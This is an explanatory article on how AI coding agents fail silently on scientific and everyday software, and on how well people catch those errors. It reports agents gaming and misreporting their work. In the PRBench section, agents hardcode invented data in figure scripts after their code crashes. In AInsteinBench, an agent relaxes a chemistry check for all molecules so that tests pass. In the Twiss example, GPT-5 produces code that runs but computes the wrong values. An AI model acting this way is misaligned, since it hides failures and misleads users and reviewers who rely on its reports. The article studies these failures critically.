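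### A nucleus calculated by a shortcut

PRBench asks for more than a repair. The agent reads a physics paper, writes the program from scratch, runs it and hands in the numbers behind the figures. Physicists at Peking University had first reproduced all 30 papers, and their results serve as reference solutions. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the method and 92% for completeness, but only 43% for the code and 21% for the numbers. The numbers have the largest weight in the total:

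0.05 × 78 + 0.30 × 43 + 0.60 × 21 + 0.05 × 92 = 34

No agent scored above 90% on all four parts for any paper.

One paper calculates the structure of atomic nuclei. Each proton and neutron moves in a field created by all the others, so the field and the particles' positions depend on each other. Traffic and travel time depend on each other in the same way. Suppose a drive to work takes 20 minutes, plus one minute for every 100 drivers, and 3,000 people would like to drive but 50 of them give up for every minute the trip takes. If we guess 2,000 drivers, the trip takes 40 minutes. But then only 1,000 people drive, so the trip takes 30 minutes, which attracts 1,500 drivers. If we keep recalculating, the numbers settle at 1,333 drivers and 33.3 minutes.

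The paper's method, Hartree–Fock, repeats its calculation until the field and the particles are consistent with each other. The agent instead chose a fixed field and solved a simplified equation for a single particle in it. The total binding energies and the sizes of the nuclei still came out reasonably well, but the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 MeV, when the test allowed an error of 0.5 MeV. For comparison, the average binding energy per particle in most nuclei is about 8 MeV. A physicist who checked only the totals could easily have accepted the program.

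In another task, the paper used k for the string tension, a measure of the force that holds quarks together. The agent mistook it for κ, a setting in modern programs for the same kind of calculation, and mixed two incompatible sets of parameters. Qiu and colleagues found more generally that agents filled gaps in a paper with the most common choice rather than the one that suited the paper.

### Accepted and invented output

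The agents rarely investigated odd results. In a task on electromagnetic fields, Codex's scripts finished without an error message but produced no data. In a task on short laser pulses, a missing step shifted the pulse by 500 femtoseconds, out of the time window, leaving almost no light where the pulse should have been. A physicist would start looking for a mistake at that point. Qiu and colleagues report that the agents usually accepted the output and almost never tested a part of the program on a simple case with a known answer.

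Sometimes the agents made up data. One paper uses a method for chains of quantum particles that improves a rough solution by sweeping back and forth along the chain. The agent's program had a sweeping stage, but it only repeated the step that produces the rough solution. The scripts for the figures didn't use the simulation's results. They drew smooth decay curves from constants written into the code, and several of these curves were wrong by orders of magnitude. The files had the required format, so the made-up data was hard to detect without reading the scripts.

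The instructions had forbidden such hardcoded results. A similar ban worked in Linghu and Wang's tests on differential equations, but the PRBench tasks are longer, and Qiu and colleagues suspect that an agent becomes less likely to follow early instructions as it writes, debugs and reruns its code. Agents typically began inventing results after their code crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly.

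Many programs were too slow for the limits, which ranged from 2 to 8 GB of memory and from 13 minutes to 6 hours per task. Agents often stored full tables where a compact form was necessary. For a chain of 15 particles with two states each, a full table has 2³⁰ entries, which take up 8.6 GB at standard precision. The limits were fair in that the organisers had chosen papers whose calculations fit within a few hours, but some low scores were due to wasteful programs rather than wrong physics.

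### When scientific guidance helps

Xu and colleagues tested whether written instructions, which saved a lot of work on the graphene reactor, also help here. Two models attempted 91 tasks with and without extra scientific material, such as equations, excerpts from papers and expert diagnoses.

| Model | Solved without guidance | Solved with guidance | Only without | Only with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
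| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 | 29 | 12 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15 | 21 | 3 | 9 |

The stronger model did slightly worse with guidance and the weaker one somewhat better, but both differences could be due to chance. If guidance made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time, and one at least as uneven as 9 to 3 about one time in seven.

In some individual cases, the guidance supplied a constraint that the code did not contain, such as how a formula should behave in a limiting case. In others, GPT-5.6 Sol kept to a supplied explanation instead of testing it, or changed more of the program than the task required. Xu and colleagues conclude that guidance has to fit the task and that the agent still has to check the guidance by running the program. The specialists' guide for the CO₂ device did fit its task.

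### Wrong tests and an impossible request

A wrong repair can also pass the tests. RDKit, a chemistry program that builds three-dimensional models of molecules, is supposed to report failure when a molecule's geometry is impossible, but it was also rejecting some valid ones. The developers relaxed one of its limits, but only for atoms in small, fused rings. An agent in *AInsteinBench* lowered the limit for every molecule, from 0.50 to 0.20. Its repair passed because the tests contained no impossible molecules, but RDKit would now build models of those too.

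A correct result can also fail a test. One agent repaired a calculation for the oxygen atom in PySCF and got the correct energy to at least nine decimal places, but it failed because its method needed about 16 rounds and the test allowed 9. Experts had reviewed the tests to remove such problems, but some remain, according to the paper. A score can therefore be too high or too low, and it is hard to say which is more common.

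In SimuScene, the model reads a description of a scene and writes a Python program that produces a video. There are no numerical tests. A vision model checks the video against a list of at least four statements, for example that a particle slows down as it climbs, and the program passes only if all of them are true. The vision model agreed with human judges on 87.8% of the videos.

With DeepSeek-R1-0528, 99.7% of the programs ran and 77.0% produced a playable video, but only 21.5% passed. In more than half of all attempts, the program ran but didn't show what the user had asked for. Given eight attempts at each scene, the model passed at least once in 52.7% of scenes, though a user would still have to recognise a correct attempt.

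This kind of judging is lenient about numbers. A spring whose swing grows by 3% per oscillation would probably pass. It can also be unfair, because GPT-4o wrote the scenes and some of them are physically impossible. In one of the paper's own examples, a ball leaves a ramp horizontally at a height of 1.2 metres and at 3 m/s, and lands after 1.6 seconds. Gravity would bring it down after

√(2 × 1.2 / 9.81) = 0.49 seconds

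The ball would travel 4.8 metres in 1.6 seconds, but the box around it is 2 metres long, so no program with correct gravity can match that description. People checked all 334 test scenes for plausibility, but this example shows that the paper's quality control can miss such errors.

### Hard tasks and fast progress

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to mostly general-purpose software, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 88.6% and Claude Fable 5 95.0% by June, according to Digital Applied (2026). Next to these figures, 47.9% on scientific software suggests that science is what makes the tasks hard. But the tests also differ in how their makers chose the tasks. (High scores on older tests may partly reflect memory, too. *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, a paper from September 2026, asks whether models have learned to solve the SWE-bench tasks or memorised them.)

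Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, chosen from 920 proposals. The tasks come from researchers' own work, such as using satellite images to sort 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drain. Reviewers made sure that each task had a checkable result and picked tasks that the newest models found difficult, so low scores were part of the design.

General tasks selected for difficulty are just as hard. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results on four tests. The first figure comes from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) and the second from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page, which also lists results for other tests.

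| Test | Subject | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | general | 84.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | general, harder tasks | 42.7% |
| SWE-bench Science | science | 47.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | science | 30.0% |

The model did better on scientific software than on the harder set of general tasks, so these scores are poor evidence that agents are worse at science than at other demanding work.

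These scores also go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 5 led Terminal-Bench-Science in August with 30.0%. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved 68.1% of the same tasks, according to Snorkel AI. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 64.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 74.6% for Fable 5.2, which came out in November. The best score more than doubled in about three months. Small differences between models mean little because scores depend on how the test is set up. Claude Fable 5.1 has 40% on Snorkel AI's list and 52.6% on Anthropic's. The gains are uneven across subjects. GPT-6 Astra solved 80% of the mathematical tasks but only about 59% of the physical science tasks and 60% of the life science tasks.

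The models tested in PRBench, AInsteinBench and SimuScene are older still, and current ones would very likely do much better. Training on similar tasks also helps. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, on scenes like those in their test, partly by rewarding it according to how vision models judged its videos. Its score rose from 11.1% to 36.9%, well above the score of every larger model they had tested.

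Future versions of Terminal-Bench-Science will drop tasks that agents have learned to solve and add tasks that challenge the strongest models of the time, so a lower best score on the next version will not mean that agents have become worse.

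## Ordinary software: code that passes its tests and is rejected by reviewers

Coding agents also fail silently in everyday programming. Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds risk models for lenders, showed this with a two-line program in the IEEE Spectrum article *Newer AI Coding Assistants Are Failing in Insidious Ways* (2026). The program loads a table and tries to make a new column by adding 1 to every value in a column called "index_value". The table has no such column, so the program crashes with an error message.

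Twiss sent the error to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for corrected code without commentary. No code can correct this error, because the data is missing. A useful answer would point that out or help the user find the cause.

GPT-4 ignored the ban on commentary three times and explained that the column was probably missing. Six times it wrote code that would report the problem, and once it repeated the original program. GPT-4.1 printed the names of the columns the table did have in nine of its ten attempts. GPT-5 returned a program that ran every time. It took the number of each row and added 1 to that, which in Python looks like this:

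```
df["new_column"] = df.index + 1
```

Suppose the missing column was a price index with the values 104, 107 and 111. The new column should contain 105, 108 and 112. GPT-5's version contains 1, 2 and 3, because it adds 1 to the row numbers, which Python counts from 0. Anyone who looks at the column will see that it is wrong, but in a longer program the column may only be used in the next calculation, and the user sees only the final total.

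Twiss suspects that newer models learned this from inexperienced users, who accept code as soon as it runs. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published the training data. The test was also small, its ban on commentary discouraged the best answer, and GPT-5 is more than a year old. Still, the test shows how a more capable model can do more damage when given an impossible request, because only the newer model could find a way around the error.

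### Half of the passing changes would not have been merged

Unlike Twiss's program, established software projects have tests and reviewers. A programmer proposes a change to the code by submitting a pull request, which contains the change and a description of it. Automatic tests run on the change, and another programmer reads it and either asks for corrections or merges it into the main version. In open-source projects, the people who make this decision are called maintainers.

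In a study from March 2026, the evaluation nonprofit METR paid four maintainers to review 296 AI-written code changes, to find out how many changes that pass the tests would also be accepted by a maintainer. The changes were attempts at repair tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and came from three projects, scikit-learn (a machine learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). Five models wrote them, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR included the other 31 to see whether the tests had rejected any good ones.

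The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. They did not know which changes came from a model, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. Reviewers disagree about style and about how complete a change should be, so some rejections reflect the reviewer's preferences more than the quality of the code.

METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if the maintainers would merge a model's work on 34% of the tasks, the corrected score is 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Across all tasks, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores.

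A more lenient standard made little difference. The maintainers also estimated, as a percentage, how close each change was to being ready to merge, and they rated about 85% of the human changes at 80% or more. When METR counted every AI change above that mark as a success, the scores were still only about half as high as those from the tests.

The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: some didn't solve the problem or contained bugs, some broke other parts of the program, and some worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two kinds are silent failures, so the share of wrong results was lower than the share of rejections. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed review only slightly more often than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures concerned only code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's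 models on code quality.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, while a human programmer would read them and submit a better version. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic tests they normally have. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents because a real reviewer would often insist on tests.

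The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the study can't show whether the gap has closed since. There is also no clear trend among the models it covers. Test scores rose about 10 percentage points per year faster than maintainers' approval rates, but the difference is only weakly significant, and it is smaller and indistinguishable from noise among models that were the best of their time.

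### Tests that reject good code

Tests can also reject valid code. METR's maintainers looked at failed attempts on 27 tasks and found one task where the tests had rejected a valid change. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark designed to be harder and more realistic.

The audit began with an automatic filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Coding agents then examined each flagged task, ran its tests and studied how models had failed. A researcher made the final decision and marked 200 tasks as broken. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and marked 249 as broken.

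In some broken tasks, the tests require details missing from the description. Suppose the task is to write a function that rejects negative prices, and a hidden test requires the exact words "price must be positive" in the error message. A model that writes "negative prices are not allowed" has done what the user wanted and still fails. In other broken tasks, the description omits a requirement or misleads the model. In still others, the tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes.

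The agents were worst at finding this last fault. The engineers chose it as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' procedure chose it in only 4.1%. When a test is too lenient, everything looks fine, as with any silent failure, whereas a test that is too strict fails a reasonable solution and somebody can ask why.

Models went from passing 23.3% of the public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a score of only 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes probably come from lenient tests and some from lucky or remembered details. OpenAI has withdrawn its advice to use the benchmark. A failed test is therefore a reason to check both the code and the test, because an agent that changes correct code until a faulty test passes makes the program worse.

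### What agents finish without help

Benchmarks give every model the same tasks, but people inside a company choose which tasks to give an agent and can step in when it gets stuck. OpenAI reported in November that its agents succeeded unaided on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. In the same report, success on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, according to EconoTimes.

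Success rates for different kinds of task varied widely around the average. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring a training run for problems, and 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. One likely reason is that such code has to be correct, run fast, and fit into a large existing system, while monitoring a training run mostly requires noticing when a number goes the wrong way.

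OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so part of the improvement could come from a better choice of tasks. The other 54% also includes tasks where a person noticed a problem and helped, so not all of them were silent failures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) recounts that researchers interviewed for OpenAI's report criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop".

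According to Google DeepMind's figures from October, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). This figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, which applies to research tasks of a certain length. It also isn't an error rate, because a developer may step in either when the agent is wrong or when the developer has only just worked out what the program should do.

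Some teams no longer write code by hand. At a conference in November, OpenAI's Brian Yang described how a team built the advertising product in ChatGPT with coding agents and no human-written code. The team still put a good deal of work into supervising the agents. According to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), it used several layers of tests, ran agents in sandboxes (closed-off environments where an agent can't damage anything else) and reviewed changes in batches. Yang described engineers as managers of agents, and listed slop and unsafe actions among the things that went wrong.

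Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to measure how much agents speed up such work. It studied 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. Three language models estimated how long an engineer would have needed to make each merged change without AI. By these estimates, 2% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2025 contained more than 24 hours' worth of work, rising to 8% a year later.

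The first figure is based on only two days out of 101, but the later quarters have hundreds of days each and the rise is clear. Epoch AI calls the estimate an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something simpler. The method also doesn't measure errors, since the models were instructed to treat every merged change as successful.

### Twice the output and no more reverts

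The best evidence that faster work need not be worse comes from a company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 of these developers. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share later reverted did not rise.

Reverting a change means undoing it after it has been merged, usually because it caused problems. People quickly notice a crash or a broken button in a product they use every day, so a large amount of obviously bad code would have shown up in this figure. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that AI-written changes break things much more often than other changes.

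Counting reverts misses silent failures, because nobody reverts a change that seems to work. If a change makes a shop's program report an average of $50 per customer instead of $10.80, the program keeps running and the change counts as a success until somebody compares the figure with the till. Developers also often leave a faulty change in place and repair it with a second one, which isn't a revert. Such repairs are common enough that Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* lists fixing problems after release among the drawbacks that studies of AI coding have found.

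The number of reverts can also grow while their share of all changes stays the same. If a company reverts 2% of its changes, 1,000 changes a month lead to 20 reverts and 2,000 lead to 40, so its customers run into twice as many problems. And each revert counts once, whether the change took down a shop or misaligned a button. In March 2026, Amazon called a meeting after a series of outages of its website and app, and press reports linked at least one of them to AI-assisted changes, according to Fortune (2026).

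The company in the study had also changed how it looked for errors. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. An unchanged revert rate could therefore mean that the code was as good as before, or that it was somewhat worse but more errors went unnoticed because fewer people were checking. Someone would have to closely examine a random sample of merged changes to tell which.

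Some problems take longer to appear than a study lasts. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, reports that the chief technology officer of Sentry and others see AI producing bloated code that is hard to maintain and slows a company down in the long run. Nobody reverts such code, because each piece of it works. The maintainers' third reason for rejection was the same complaint, but here it comes from people who merged the code and then had to work with it.

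### Right once and right every time

A user who gets one good result from an agent has learned that it can do the task, but not that it will do it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark by Google researchers, measures this difference with 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question.

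People also get some of these questions wrong. Four people attempted each of 136 original questions with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, typically in about a minute, and 90.8% of their answers were right. That figure somewhat overstates their accuracy, because the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four could solve; before they did, it was 80.3%. Each person answered a question only once, so the study has no human equivalent of the 86%.

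The questions aren't programming tasks, and most of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images. But the distinction matters a lot for coding agents, because a long task has many steps and one wrong step can spoil the result. If each step is right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all n steps are right is pⁿ.

| Each step right | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
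|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | 54% | 22% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time would seem almost perfect to anyone who watched a single step, but it would get a 50-step task entirely right only about one time in five. Small improvements in reliability therefore let agents handle much longer tasks. Going from 97% to 99% nearly triples the success rate at 50 steps.

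Real agents do better than the first row suggests because they can notice a mistake and go back. Suppose tests catch nine out of ten wrong steps and the agent then corrects them. Only 0.3% of steps remain wrong, and the chance of getting all 50 right rises from 22% to 86%. This explains much of why agents work as well as they do. But the remaining mistakes are all ones the tests could not detect. Better tests therefore mean fewer wrong programs, though a larger proportion of those run without reporting an error.

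The formula's other assumption, independence, doesn't hold very well either. In Mehta's tests, GPT-5 failed some bug-fixing tasks on every attempt. The chance of success is close to 100% for some tasks and close to zero for others, and a user can't tell from the average which kind they have.

### Who reads all the code

All this code needs review, and the number of reviewers hasn't doubled along with it. In the study of 802 developers, He and colleagues compared AI-written changes with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written changes waited longer for review and drew more comments, but they needed no more rounds of revision, so the delay doesn't seem to come from worse code. The company kept up mainly by sending more changes past human reviewers, and towards the end it let an AI system approve some automatically.

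A survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, suggests that this situation is common. It had 377 respondents in the US and Europe, 325 of whom answered every question, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Kerner (2026) notes in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that the survey's sponsor was CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. CodeRabbit benefits from a shortage of human reviewers, so the 45% deserves some caution, but the finding agrees with what He and colleagues measured.

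In the survey, 82% of respondents said developers manually review most or all AI-generated changes before merging them. These reviews are often shallow, though. When asked how well they understand what they approve, 58% said they grasp the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check whether the code runs and passes its tests. Review by that last group adds little beyond running the code and its tests. Pull requests have also grown, according to 67% of respondents, and Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, says people skim because nobody can read all the code line by line.

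Of the respondents, 47% said their organisation relies on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. An agent that misread the request when writing the code may well misread it again when reviewing it. Even a different model can miss such errors, as the judge in *MintEval* did. Most respondents had a person verify what an AI reviewer flags, which guards against false alarms but doesn't catch errors the reviewer misses.

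Few of these organisations would know if the arrangement wasn't working. Only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks how many defects reach the finished product, while 30% said it tracks how much AI its developers use. Responsibility for failures is also unclear. If one agent wrote the code, another reviewed it and an automatic system merged it, 48% would hold the person who requested the change accountable, and 14% the person who approved it.

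When there is too much code for anyone to read properly, reviewers can concentrate on the risky parts. CodeRabbit lets most of its own low-risk changes through without human review. Gill recommends sending changes to payments, access rights, databases or the interfaces that other programs depend on to an engineer responsible for that area, whoever or whatever wrote them. This seems sensible, because it uses scarce expertise where a mistake would do the most harm. It depends on recognising which changes are risky, though, and 68% of respondents said their reviewers don't consistently know.

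## Marketing professionals and engineering students asked to find the AI's errors

Unlike reviewers in software companies, many people who use AI to analyse data can't read the code, so they have to judge an analysis by the model's description of it. Virk and Liu (2025) tested this with marketing and sales professionals in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*. The participants knew that the AI made mistakes and had a reason to look for them, but they overlooked many, including some that took no technical knowledge to see. Engineering students in another study were much better at finding errors in short physics solutions, probably because they could work out the answers themselves.

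### Eight analyses of TV sales

The first survey had ten participants from the US and the UK. All used marketing data at least once a month, and none had worked in programming or data science. They judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a fictional TV company. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, had written the code, run it, and described its methods and results in plain language. Virk and Liu corrected the descriptions where they didn't match the code. Every analysis already had at least one flaw, so they did not plant any errors.

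Each task came with a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants first had to restate the AI's method in their own words, and the three best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. Even so, they did not catch any flaw consistently. Many flaws were spotted by only one participant, and all ten missed some that could lead to a bad business decision.

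Of the flaws that participants found, 72% concerned data science, 33% concerned marketing, and 41% could be seen without expertise in either. A flaw can belong to more than one group. The paper doesn't report what proportion of each kind participants caught, but the figures do show that people without technical training can sometimes criticise technical work.

Spotting several of the missed flaws required only ordinary business sense. One task was to explain why sales jumped on certain dates. The analysis ignored holidays, and most participants missed this, although seasonal demand is basic knowledge in marketing. Another task was to find the prices, advertising budgets and other factors that would maximise sales. The model considered only values the company had already used, so it could not recommend a larger advertising budget than before. Nobody objected, though this flaw is debatable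 because the task specified "reasonable ranges". A third task was to estimate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200. The model tried only $1,000, which half the participants noticed.

In a fourth task, the model compared two ways of predicting sales and recommended the one with the lower mean squared error, which is the average of the squared prediction errors. That average was about 134 million, and its square root, about 11,600, is a typical error in the same units as the sales. A prediction with that error is nearly useless if sales are around 20,000 but very good if they are around a million. The description didn't compare the error with the size of the sales, so it showed only that one method beat the other. One marketing associate saw no obvious deficiency and liked the idea of comparing two models, but a chief marketing officer complained that nothing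 backed up the results.

Participants noticed wrong statements more often than missing ones. For example, when the AI chose factors that might help predict sales, nobody named one that it should have added. Omissions are hard to notice because they leave no wrong statement in the description, as with the graphene model that left out etching.

Virk and Liu suspected that people overlook the AI's decisions when those decisions are buried in paragraphs, and accept a decision when they can't think of an alternative. So in a second survey, 18 new participants saw analyses divided into numbered steps. For half of these analyses, each step also came with two alternatives.

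The steps seemed to help participants notice the flaw in the price task, which 8 of 9 did, compared with 5 of 10 in the first survey. With alternatives added, only 4 of 9 noticed it. These groups are too small to support firm conclusions. Even if the layout made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the surveys would appear about one time in seven. The model had also written new analyses for the second survey, so the layout was not the only change. On four other tasks, participants who saw alternatives found far more flaws than the others, but not the flaws the alternatives pointed to. The alternatives may simply have made people think longer.

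### Physics solutions, right and wrong

All of these analyses were flawed, so a participant who objected to everything would have looked like a good reviewer. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, also tested whether people recognise correct work.

The researchers first gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of questions from two standard multiple-choice tests of basic physics, 100 times each. The model answered correctly in 76% of its attempts at mechanics and 57% at electricity and magnetism. On two mechanics questions, it chose the same wrong option all 100 times, so asking again would not have exposed the error.

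Then 38 engineering students each judged four of the model's solutions, each an answer with a brief reason. All the students had taken or were taking a course in at least one of the two subjects.

| Solution | Students who judged it correctly, of 38 |
|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 36 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 34 |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 |

The students rejected wrong solutions 92% of the time and accepted right ones 79% of the time, so they were good at catching errors and, if anything, too suspicious. These figures contradict Deutsch and Oca's own conclusion that students do not reliably detect errors, as well as their statement at one point that students were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones.

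Reviewers' excessive suspicion becomes a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose a model produces 1,000 solutions, 950 of them right, and reviewers make mistakes at the same rates as these students. They will reject 46 of the 50 wrong solutions, but also about 200 of the right ones, so four out of five rejections will be mistaken. Reviewers who are repeatedly told that their objections were wrong will probably object less.

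Confidence was a poor indicator of correctness. Participants were highly confident in most of their judgments, whether right or wrong, and several of the students who accepted a wrong solution were very sure it was correct.

Students who used AI more often made fewer correct judgments. The correlation was −0.36, on a scale where −1 would mean that the heaviest user always did worst. Deutsch and Oca describe this as lower accuracy in detecting the AI's errors, but the score covers all four judgments, and in 16 of the 22 mistakes a student rejected a correct solution. The heavier users may have rejected more correct solutions rather than missed more errors.

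Even a clear link between AI use and missed errors would not show that using AI weakens judgment. Some students may use AI more because they find physics hard, and they would judge solutions less well with or without it. A study with four questions and 38 students can't tell these explanations apart. To do that, researchers would have to test the students' physics beforehand or randomly assign who uses AI for a term.

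### Why people accept wrong answers

The students could solve each problem themselves and compare answers, but the marketing professionals had no sales forecast of their own to compare with the model's. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, that people can struggle to tell a reliable assistant from an unreliable one without some independent idea of the answer.

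Participants answered 30 questions, half of them about physics, and then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually an AI. The questions were so hard that students in an earlier trial chose the right one of two options only 47% of the time. The researchers had told the AI which option to argue for. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation soon adjusted. An assistant with a record of right answers persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of wrong answers 21%. Other participants never learned the correct answers, like users of a program that fails silently. The assistant that had been right persuaded these participants 38% of the time and the one that had been wrong 48%, figures the paper treats as equal.

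Access to an AI's answer can also make people less careful. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions and the AI model so that its advice was nearly always wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 3%. In another, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

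People may also trust such advice more because it comes from a machine. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisors 83% of the time and human ones 65%. Better arguments could explain some of the gap, since the AI had an answer ready for every objection and the human advisors were ordinary participants.

A good explanation makes an answer more convincing whether or not the answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from AI responses, half of which were wrong. Some responses included an explanation, some links to sources, some both, and some neither.

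| Added to the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Agreement with wrong answers was so high because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong on their own. The explanation raised agreement in both columns, so it persuaded people without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. One wrong response put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Dividing the two gives about half. When a wrong explanation contradicted itself like this, agreement was still 70%, compared with 83% for consistent ones.

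Deutsch and Oca cite a study in which Kabir and colleagues examined ChatGPT's answers to programming questions from Stack Overflow. More than half the answers were wrong, and participants overlooked the errors in nearly 40% of cases. They often preferred ChatGPT's answers over correct human ones because ChatGPT's were clear and sounded professional.

### Professionals miss errors too

Programming experience gives only limited protection. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professional developers each do two security tasks, one with the assistant GitHub Copilot and one without. In the harder task, the program had to get permission to read a user's Gmail account and count the unread messages. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got the program working, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of 22 without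 it, in 62 minutes on average.

None of the programs the researchers examined was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the easier task, the program had to connect safely to a server, which identifies itself with a digital certificate. The program should check that the certificate is genuine and that it belongs to the right server. All 44 developers left out the second check, which is like confirming that a passport is real without looking at the name. The program still works normally, so the omission shows only when an attacker presents a genuine certificate for a different server. The developers knew the researchers would assess security, but across both tasks they called their own solution insecure only 11 times.

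*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study of this question, though it is now dated. In it, 33 people at Stanford and elsewhere solved security tasks with an early OpenAI coding model, while 14 others worked without AI. The AI users wrote less secure code on four of five tasks. On a database task, 36% of them wrote code that let attackers insert their own commands, compared with 7% of the others. On every task, the AI users also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the others did. Across all tasks combined, the difference in security narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056, against the usual limit of 0.05). Among the AI users, those who wrote secure solutions trusted the model less.

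*HiLDe* (2025), a paper about a coding interface, reports that related studies confirmed the Stanford result. The overview by Mousavi and colleagues describes more mixed evidence. An experiment by Sandoval and colleagues with 58 students found at most 10% more critical security bugs with AI. Asare and colleagues found that Copilot made code more secure on the harder of their two tasks, with no significant difference on the easier one. Mousavi's own experiment found no significant difference in security either way. These studies used other tasks and models, so they don't refute the Stanford result, but they give little reason to expect that AI generally makes code less secure. The finding that AI users are overconfident is better supported, although Mousavi and colleagues also found overconfidence in developers without Copilot. Schneier (2024), in *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure*,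 had already cautioned that the Stanford result applied to the programmers and assistants of that time.

Scientists who program often do little more than run AI-written code to check it. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 researchers' accounts of one occasion when they had used AI for code. To judge the result, 53% ran the code, 19% read it, 8% compared the output with a known result and 3% used a test suite. Some did more than one of these, and some may have done checks they didn't mention. The researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably linked to which checks they reported. It was more closely linked to their confidence in the AI and in themselves.

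Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, and 99% had at some point accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. That figure doesn't measure how often this happens, and most programmers have surely approved a colleague's bug too. More worryingly, 93% said AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterwards. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, suggests a reason. Programmers have to understand unfamiliar code before they can change it by hand, but they can approve an AI-written change that passes its tests while mistakenly believing they understand it.

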